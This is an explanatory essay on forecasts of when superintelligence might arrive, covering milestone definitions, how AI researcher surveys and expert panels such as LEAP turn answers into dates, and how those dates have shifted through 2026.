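# Could superintelligence arrive earlier than expert forecasts suggest?

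## What counts as superintelligence and what a forecast of it says

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described an intellect far beyond human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) used that wording to introduce an early poll of AI researchers on when superintelligence might exist. A chess program that beats every grandmaster falls far short of this definition because it outperforms humans only at chess.

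Interest in when superintelligence might arrive comes largely from an argument about what would follow human-level AI. If people can build a machine about as intelligent as themselves, that machine might build a better one, and so on, until machines far surpass humans. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. AI researchers who answer surveys mostly expect human-level AI around the middle of the century, while some forecasters now expect superintelligence within a few years. These dates differ partly because people disagree about what will happen, and partly because they are predicting different events, often under similar names.

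### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. People who use the term agree on little else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions. The one from the company OpenAI refers to "most economically valuable work". Another, based on psychometric testing, gives OpenAI's model GPT-4 a score of 27% and its successor GPT-5 a score of 57%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition than most. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five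 times the cost of the human labor.

The largest surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but its meaning has changed. Müller and Bostrom chose the term to avoid the associations of older labels, and defined it as a machine able to practice "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They later thought they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses a much stricter definition, under which unaided machines must accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken literally, this means HLMI has not arrived if machines do even one task worse or at greater expense than people do. Respondents were to judge feasibility, not adoption, and to leave aside work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

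The same researchers also asked respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so achieving HLMI should mean achieving FAOL, or nearly so. But respondents' forecasts for the two were almost seventy years apart, and Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap.

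Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon tend to use other milestones, which track the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts, starts with the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean AI that can automate all white-collar work. The coding and research milestones both depend on what a company would prefer,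 which makes them easy to picture but hard for outsiders to check.

| Milestone | Standard of comparison | Range of work | Physical work? | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | World's best researchers, without AI | AI research | No | None given |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90th-percentile professional | Most non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Five times human labor |
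| Top-expert-dominating AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | No | None given |
| Superintelligence | Best humans, by a wide margin | Virtually all cognitive work | No | None given |
| HLMI (2023 survey) | Human workers | Every task | Yes, as worded | Cheaper than humans |
| FAOL (2023 survey) | Human workers | Every occupation | Yes, as worded | Cheaper than humans |

The first four rows run roughly from less to more demanding, but AGI's position is uncertain because a machine could excel at AI research before or after it matched people at law or accounting. HLMI and FAOL fall outside this order because both include manual work and require machines to be cheaper than people. A machine that out-thought every living scientist but could not wire a house for less than an electrician charges would be superintelligent, yet HLMI would not have arrived. A late date for HLMI therefore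 does not rule out an earlier date for superintelligence, although survey designers have usually assumed that HLMI comes first.

That assumption shaped how Müller and Bostrom asked about superintelligence. They asked how likely it was that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI, rather than asking for a year. The median answers were 10% and 75%. When Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in 2023, the medians were 10% and 60%. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave HLMI an even chance by 2047. By a rough calculation, a 60% chance of superintelligence within the following 30 years then implies at least a 30% chance by 2077 (0.5 × 0.6), since superintelligence could also arrive by then if HLMI came after 2047 and superintelligence followed quickly. The answers do not settle a median date for superintelligence,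 and quoting 2047 as the experts' date for it confuses it with HLMI.

Some people with short timelines make the same substitution. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts both the superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI as superintelligence, because he expects the first to lead soon to the rest. He may be right, but that is a prediction about what happens after a milestone, and a forecaster can expect the milestone to be reached without accepting that prediction.

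Forecasts can also differ in which event they date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably affects the economy. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The date at issue here is when the capability first exists.

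### Time horizons

Nobody can measure the distance to superintelligence directly, so forecasters use nearer-term signs of progress. The best known is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, so an AI with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons for software tasks.

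A model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Sarma and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success in METR's December 2025 evaluation. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panelists a starting figure of 1.5 hours, which was lower because it was for 80% success. It is also hard to translate a horizon into a milestone such as an automated coder. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to one, or whether any finite horizon would. Furthermore, horizons are measured on long software tasks with checkable results, which are only a small part of cognitive work.

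### Reading a forecast

A forecast of this kind is a spread of probability over years, and the date that people quote from it is one point on the spread. Forecasters commonly report the years by which they give the event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The 50% point is the median date. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave median answers of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for these three points. The gap after 2040 is longer than the gap before it, which is typical because a predicted date can't be earlier than the present but can be centuries away. A few very late answers pulled the average of the 50% dates out to 2081, four decades after the median, which is a good reason to prefer medians. Even that average left out the 4% of respondents who answered "never" at the 50% mark.

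Some median dates are conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as their median for AGI, assuming that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. They thought this was 80% likely, so they put the chance of AGI by 2050 nearer 40% (half of 80%) than 50%, and their unconditional median would be somewhat later.

Suppose HLMI arrives in 2027. Grace and colleagues' pooled forecast gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so it would be twenty years ahead of the median date. This would not refute the forecast, since events with a 10% chance happen often. But it would be evidence in favor of a forecast that had given HLMI a 50% chance by 2027. That forecast would have given the outcome five times as much probability, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favor it by five to one.

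The outcome would count much more heavily against a forecaster who had given it almost no chance, say one in a thousand. Repeated misses in the same direction would also count heavily. For example, five of ten milestones, each with its own forecast, might arrive before their 10% points. If the milestones were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster (one whose 10% chances come true a tenth of the time) would see five or more arrive that early about once in 600 attempts. AI milestones are not independent, because one burst of progress can bring many of them forward together, so such a run is more likely than that. It would still be far stronger evidence against the forecaster than any single surprise. Forecasters can also expect progress too soon. If AGI had not appeared by 2031, that would count against someone who gave it a 90% chance by 2030.

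### Who the experts are

Reports of what "experts" expect draw on three groups of people, who know different things.

The respondents to the big surveys are published AI researchers. Grace and colleagues got responses from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 round in the same series. These researchers know the technology from working on it but, as Grace and colleagues point out, they have no known talent for forecasting, and much of what determines the date, such as investment and politics, lies outside their field.

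Employees of AI companies see models before release and watch their colleagues use them, so they may notice a change in the pace of progress months before anyone else. A reader has to weigh this better information against their motive to predict rapid progress, since their companies raise money on the promise of it.

Professional forecasters make predictions for a living or as a serious discipline. The best known are superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. They are skilled at handling probabilities and base rates but may not know much about AI, and their accuracy about next year's elections may not carry over to an event without precedent. Professional forecasters also include the AI Futures Project, though its members specialize in AI and build quantitative models of its progress.

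The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so its "expert median" summarizes the opinions of a quite different population from the one Grace and colleagues surveyed.

### Two questions about the dates

Superintelligence could arrive earlier than the experts' median date, because forecasters who name a median put half of the probability before it. It is harder to say whether the stated median is likely to be too late, and whether forecasters give the early years enough probability.

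Two forecasters might agree on a median of 2047 while one gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and the other gives it 1%. A government deciding whether to prepare for superintelligence this decade should care much more about that disagreement than about the shared median. A forecaster who allows for a sudden breakthrough but misjudges the ordinary pace of progress could also get the median badly wrong and the early probability about right.

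By December 2026, OpenAI had published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) also records a score of 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematical questions. Large effects on employment and economic output had not appeared. AI companies still depended on human researchers, although Lifland and colleagues expected the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027.

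## How surveys and panels turn expert opinion into a date

The median date of 2047 for HLMI was calculated from three numbers given by each respondent to the 2023 survey. The answers ranged from a few years to "never". Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three numbers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Other reasonable choices would have produced a different year, and the wording of the question affects the date far more than the choice of curve does.

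### Who answers

For its 2023 survey, the Berkeley research group AI Impacts tried to write to everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports working addresses for 18,459 people, 15% of whom answered at least one question. The group's 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at two of those conferences, and 17% of them took part. AI Impacts first tested the 2023 survey on two small groups and offered one of them $50. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts made everyone the same offer.

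When 85% of the people invited do not reply, those who do may hold unusual opinions. People who worry about superintelligence, for example, might be more willing to fill in a survey about it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". She adds that 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have left because they disliked the questions. The researchers did find one bias, which probably made the pooled date slightly too late. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as invitees in general, and Grace and colleagues found that these respondents expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than those from elsewhere.

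Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. The researchers find this reassuring because it suggests that few respondents had an ideological stake in the answer. But it also means that the pooled date is based mostly on quick guesses made during a survey that took about 15 minutes.

### Two ways of asking when

To keep the survey short, the researchers gave each person a random selection of questions. The HLMI question went to enough people to yield 1,714 usable answers, and the FAOL question yielded 774. Half of the respondents got a fixed-probabilities version, in which they said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got a fixed-years version, in which they gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For FAOL the last figure was 50 years. The difference began as a mistake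 in an earlier survey, and the researchers kept it so that results would stay comparable.)

Respondents who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Someone with a settled opinion would give the same forecast in both versions. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so the gap must come almost entirely from the form of the question. Earlier surveys found a gap in the same direction. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives a combined figure of 24 years, or 2047.

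The raw answers look like rough guesses. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the survey for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), lists them. The median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years from people who named years, and 10%, 30% and 50% from people who named probabilities. So the typical respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2028 when naming years, but by 2033 when naming probabilities.

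### Fitting and averaging the curves

The researchers needed a complete forecast from each person to combine the two versions of the question, but each person's answers gave only three points. They therefore fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, to each person's answers. Each curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs toward 100%. Its form depends on two numbers, one that stretches or shrinks the wait and one that controls how tightly the probability clusters around the middle. Software picks the two numbers that bring the curve closest to the three answers.

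The researchers first discarded sets of answers in which the probability fell over time, because the chance that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later. They converted "never" to 100 million years, and report that the exact number made no difference to the result.

They then averaged the curves year by year. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that HLMI arrives within t years, and so on for N people, the pooled forecast is

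F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and the pooled median is the value of t at which F(t) reaches 50%. The researchers average probabilities because averaging years would be hopeless. The mean of the raw answers for the 50% point of FAOL was about 784,000 years, against a median answer of 70, and fewer than one "never" in a hundred answers is enough to do that.

A pooled median can differ from the median of the individual medians, as three invented respondents show. Ana's median is 10 years, Ben's is 30 and Chloe's is 100. Each has a gamma curve, with these probabilities of HLMI:

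| Years after the survey | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 11% | 0% | 20% |
| 20 | 66% | 31% | 0% | 32% |
| 30 | 76% | 50% | 1% | 42% |
| 40 | 82% | 65% | 3% | 50% |

The median of the three medians is 30 years, but the pooled median is 40. Ana expects HLMI early and leaves a 24% chance that it takes more than 30 years, while Chloe puts that chance at 99%. At the 30-year mark, Ana is 26 points above an even chance and Chloe is 49 points below it, so the average falls short of 50%. If Ana became 98% sure of HLMI within 30 years but kept her median at 10, and the other forecasts stayed the same, the pooled median would drop to about 30 years.

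The top row matters more for anyone worried about an early arrival. The group's 20% chance within ten years is nearly double Ben's figure, and almost all of it comes from Ana. Among respondents to the real survey who named probabilities, a minority also gave very high figures, which raised the mean chance of HLMI within ten years to 18%, compared with a median of 10%. The pooled 10% chance by 2027 also depends heavily on people who expected HLMI soon, so it does not simply reflect what a typical AI researcher believed.

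### How much the choices matter

Adamczewski tested several of these steps by changing them. The gamma distribution fits some respondents' answers badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave HLMI or a similar milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three answers exactly. The pooled forecast hardly changed, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

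The pooling method made a larger difference. Adamczewski took the median of everyone's probabilities in each year instead of the mean. With the three invented respondents, this would reproduce Ben's curve and give 30 years. In the survey data, the median curve started below the mean curve and later rose above it for every milestone he plotted, so it gave less probability to both early and very late dates. He had very little confidence that the median was an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same answer whether one pools probabilities or years.

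Forecasters often recommend another method, the geometric average of the odds, which gives extreme opinions more weight. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric method gives about 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average barely moves, to 5.05%, while the geometric result falls to about 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use the geometric method directly, because a single answer of 0% makes the result zero. But he found that the ordinary average gave roughly what the geometric method would give if every probability below 10% were raised to 10% and every one above 90% were lowered to 90%. The published curve therefore barely reflects the difference between a respondent who thinks early HLMI unlikely and one who thinks it practically impossible. Whether that is a flaw depends on how much one trusts AI researchers to tell the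 two apart.

His most consequential choice was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pool the answers with equal weight. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His other changes left the separate medians for HLMI and FAOL almost unchanged, so nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from including the FAOL answers. His practical reason for combining them was that, of seven academic papers he found that cited either date, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the FAOL date. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes his work as an improvement on the earlier analysis.

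Adamczewski also wanted the results to show how much researchers disagree. Asked in effect about full automation by 2048, a quarter of them gave it less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The narrow band that Grace and colleagues drew around their curve reflects how precisely a large sample estimates the average opinion, so it would be narrow even if no two respondents agreed.

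### Tasks and occupations

In the 2023 survey, the pooled median date was 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL) and 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). According to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an online post about the discrepancy, Grace meant "task" to be a very broad term, so that a whole occupation is one complicated task. On that reading, FAOL should, if anything, come first. Yet its date was more than sixty years later than HLMI's in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023.

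The raw answers for HLMI and FAOL are further apart than the medians suggest. Respondents who named probabilities for HLMI typically gave it a 50% chance within 40 years, while those who named probabilities for FAOL typically gave it a 10% chance within 50 years.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations without choosing among them. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people who answered about FAOL may have allowed for wars and other disasters. This could explain some of the gap, but explaining all of it would require a lot of pessimism. The pooled HLMI forecast reaches about 80% around 2110. To lower that to 50%, respondents would have to see about a 38% chance of a disruption severe enough to delay full automation into the next century (0.8 × 0.62 ≈ 0.5).

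The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate are likely to give a later date for automating all jobs.

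People may also have read the questions differently. While testing the wording, the researchers got the impression that some people thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. Others may have thought FAOL required employers to adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

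The survey can't show which of these explanations is right, but the answer matters for forecasting superintelligence. If respondents gave later dates for FAOL because they were thinking of plumbing and surgery, or of reluctant employers, the extra decades have little bearing on when machines will surpass people at cognitive work, and Adamczewski's combined date of 2073 is too late as an estimate of that. If thinking about particular jobs made people notice real obstacles, then 2047 is the less considered answer.

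In a third set of questions, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance AI in their own specialty had covered since they entered it. If it had covered a fifth of the distance in 5 years, for example, the rest would take another 20 at the same pace. The median wait calculated this way was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL. This is only a partial check on those forecasts, because it applies to single areas of AI, and the slowest area would delay a machine that had to do everything.

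### The second step to superintelligence

None of these questions is about superintelligence. The surveys cover it only through separate questions about how long after HLMI it would arrive. Müller and Bostrom asked such a question in 2012 and 2013, and AI Impacts asked 282 people a similar one in 2023.

AI Impacts' question fits superintelligence only loosely. Respondents estimated the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", which a note defined as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine that was only as good as a human lawyer but cost a thousandth as much could therefore qualify, which would make the answers too high for superintelligence. But "all professions" includes manual ones, which would make the answers too low.

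Getting a date from the answers takes some guesswork. The median answer for 2 years after HLMI is 10% in both surveys, and the one for 30 years after is 60% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and 75% in Müller and Bostrom's. If the probability rises in a straight line between those points, it reaches 50% about 24 years after HLMI in the AI Impacts survey and about 19 years after in Müller and Bostrom's. Adding these gaps to the median dates for HLMI gives roughly 2071 and 2059. But adding two medians does not generally give the median of the total, and because forecasts of this kind have long tails on the late side, the true medians would probably be later still. The calculation also assumes that the gap is the same whether HLMI arrives in 2030 or in 2100.

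That assumption matters most for the early years. The pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and respondents gave superintelligence a 10% chance within two years of HLMI. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of superintelligence by 2029 through this route. However, someone may expect HLMI very soon because they expect AI to speed up its own development, and they would then expect superintelligence to follow quickly. If the chance of a two-year transition were 50% given HLMI by 2027, the result would be 5%. The published results don't pair respondents' answers to the two questions, so they don't show whether people who expected HLMI early also expected a faster transition.

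AI Impacts asked separate groups of respondents two further questions about an intelligence explosion. One group considered the argument that, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In this group, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The other group estimated the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up global technological progress, for example tenfold. Their median answers were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.

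So the typical respondent thought a tenfold speedup within thirty years more likely (80%) than machines vastly better than people (60%). These views are compatible, because a very large number of machines, each about as able as a good human scientist, might speed up research tenfold without any one of them being superintelligent. But the figures come from different people answering vague questions, and wording has changed answers by at least this much elsewhere in the survey.

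### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. It chose more than 300 experts and questions them every month, along with 60 superforecasters and a sample of the American public. At the start, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who worked on AI policy. Because the same people answer repeatedly, a change in the results is more likely to come from people changing their minds than from different people replying. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing.

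When organizers pick a panel by hand, critics can argue that the choice of experts determined the forecast. In the early results, 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. A somewhat different mix of professions would therefore probably not have changed the forecasts much.

LEAP's organizers also had to decide who would judge whether a vaguely defined event had happened. They made the panel the judge and had panelists forecast its verdict. This gives each question a definite answer, but the forecasts are easy to misreport. In an early round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, beats any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel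 would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, but the institute reported this as a 23% chance that it would happen.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the experts had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability, and the pseudonymous writer titotal later explained the mistake in detail. An expert who is certain that the panel will split 77 to 23 against the rapid scenario would answer 23%, while giving that scenario almost no chance of winning the vote. Another expert might give the same answer with much less certainty, so nobody can recover the probabilities from the vote shares. The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

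The institute avoided this problem when it asked about AGI in the spring of 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and the year they expected this if it happened. These are real probabilities, although they still concern the panel's opinion. The institute's definition of AGI includes only systems on sale, and they must match how well professionals performed in 2025. A company might have such a system for months before selling it, and a majority of the panel might take longer to be persuaded that it was good enough at both tax law and architecture, for example. The panel might therefore agree some time after the capability first exists. It could also agree too early, if an impressive product persuaded it before anyone had tested the product in all the occupations that the definition covers.

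### From a conditional date to an overall one

The experts' median of 2050 for AGI assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the experts thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the median is the year in which the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, that year is about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or near 2057.

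This calculation assumes the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. If more of it falls early in that period, as is usual for a forecast that tails off, the median is a year or two earlier. The calculation also combines the median answers to two questions as if one person had given both. Experts who doubt that AGI will arrive this century probably also expect it late if it does arrive, but measuring this effect would require individual answers. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall median must be later than 2047 as well.

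The correction moves the median about seven years later, but it moves the year when the chance reaches 25% only about three years later, from 2039 to 2042. The HLMI date of 2047 would need a similar correction, since it assumes that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues did not ask how likely such a disruption was. If respondents had put the chance of a disruption that ruled out HLMI at 10%, their overall chance of HLMI by 2047 would have been 45% instead of 50%.

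## How the estimated dates have moved

People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and a common complaint is that the dates are always about twenty years away. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) by examining 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. If people say "twenty years" whatever the decade, their dates carry little information about AI. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median date of 2047, 24 years ahead, which would fit the pattern.

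The evidence for the pattern is weak. Nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the 15-to-25-year range. Even a random sample of 95 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points on that share, and this sample was not random because it included only published predictions. People who expected human-level AI in two centuries, or had no idea when to expect it, had less reason to publish a prediction. The predictions also came from different people in different decades, so the clustering doesn't show that any one person kept postponing the date.

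A forecaster can keep postponing the date without making a mistake. For example, a forecaster might think that each year, if human-level AI has not yet arrived, it has a 3.4% chance of arriving. The chance of waiting more than twenty years is then 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the median date is twenty years away. Each year that passes without human-level AI moves that date back by a year. Evidence against this forecast would build up slowly, because even if it were right, there would be a one-in-eight chance of going sixty years without human-level AI.

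### Surveys, panels and forecasting sites

Surveys that repeat a question are a better test of whether the predicted wait stays the same. The table gives the main median dates and how far away each was at the time of the survey.

| Asked | Who answered | Milestone | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's respondents | HLMI (most professions) | 2040 | 27 |
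| 2016 | AI researchers | HLMI (every task) | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | HLMI (every task) | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | HLMI (every task) | 2047 | 24 |
| 2016 | AI researchers | FAOL | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | FAOL | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | FAOL | 2116 | 93 |
| 2025 | Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | AGI (the site's criteria) | About 2030 | 5 |
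| February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety | AGI (over 90% of all jobs) | 2033 | 7 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | AGI, if the panel agrees by 2100 that it exists | 2050 | 24 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | AGI, on the same condition | 2047 | 21 |
| August 2026 | Three AI Futures Project forecasters | Automated coder | November 2027 to January 2030 | 1 to 3 |

Only the six rows for AI researchers repeat a question over several years, so the table as a whole does not show a single trend. AI Impacts kept its questions almost identical between rounds so that it could measure change. The date for HLMI is 21 years later in the second row than in the first, but the 2016 survey had different respondents and used the stricter definition.

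In that series, the estimated date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The expected wait shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, so these researchers were not just repeating a customary number of years. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and AI was in the news throughout 2023.

The thirteen-year move doesn't seem to come from a change in who answered. The 2023 survey drew on authors from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest. Sampling luck is also an unlikely explanation, because among people who named years for fixed probabilities, a shift this large would have been very improbable if opinion had stayed the same (p = 0.0001). Even the version of the question that produced later dates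 in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the two versions combined had a year earlier.

The estimated date for FAOL first moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. When a date is more than a century away, a modest change in opinion can shift it by decades. Between 2022 and 2023, the estimated waits for FAOL and HLMI fell by nearly the same proportion, 35% and 37% respectively.

Forecasts for particular tasks have moved in both directions. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and those for 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016. The survey method may explain some of these delays. AI Impacts asked respondents how far in the future each task was, even for tasks that AI had arguably already done, so a task that people in 2016 expected by 2021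 could only get a later date in 2023. That explanation works less well for occupations. The dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons also moved later than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. The date for AI researchers matters most for superintelligence, since machines that can do AI research might speed up everything else.

Researchers' views about what follows HLMI have changed much less. Their median estimate of the chance that machines would far surpass people within two years of HLMI has stayed at 10%. Their median estimate for within thirty years was 50% in 2016, somewhat lower than in the surveys before and after. If their answers now imply an earlier date for superintelligence, that is almost entirely because they expect HLMI sooner.

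Among these sources, the expected wait has shrunk most, proportionally, on Metaculus, where volunteers forecast AGI against detailed published criteria. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates there fell from 50 years away to five years away as of 2025, even for versions of AGI that include robotics. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer and can revise their forecasts at any time, so they react to news much faster than an occasional survey can, though they may also overreact.

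The LEAP panel had not previously updated a forecast for AGI, but it had answered a related question twice. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to place AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the averages rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Individual answers moved in both directions, with about 15% of participants moving up by more than one level and 11% moving down by more than one.

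Who is surveyed can affect the estimated date more than several years of news. The 59 leaders in AI safety surveyed before an invitation-only meeting gave a median of 2033, and 73% of them thought there was at least an even chance of AGI by 2035. Their definition includes physical jobs, which several said had made their dates later. But people who expect AGI in the distant future seldom make a career of AI safety, so a group like this will tend to give early dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another group, most of whom claimed some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, while the researchers asked about the same milestone in nearly the same words gave 2047.

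### The AI Futures Project

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario was one way events might unfold, and its authors' median dates were already later than 2027. Those dates moved later during 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote that November that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now tended to say "around 2030". By the turn of the year, his median for the automated coder was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

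Their ranges around these medians were wide. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland's corresponding years were 2028 and 2165.

In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, what the scenario describes for the start of 2027, 21 months after its publication, would come about 32 months after publication, near the end of 2027. What it describes for the end of 2027 would come in the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow, though they had not yet allowed for AI speeding up AI research.

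The dates then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that by April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reasons concerned METR's time horizons for software tasks. Newly tested models had continued a fast trend, and Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one.

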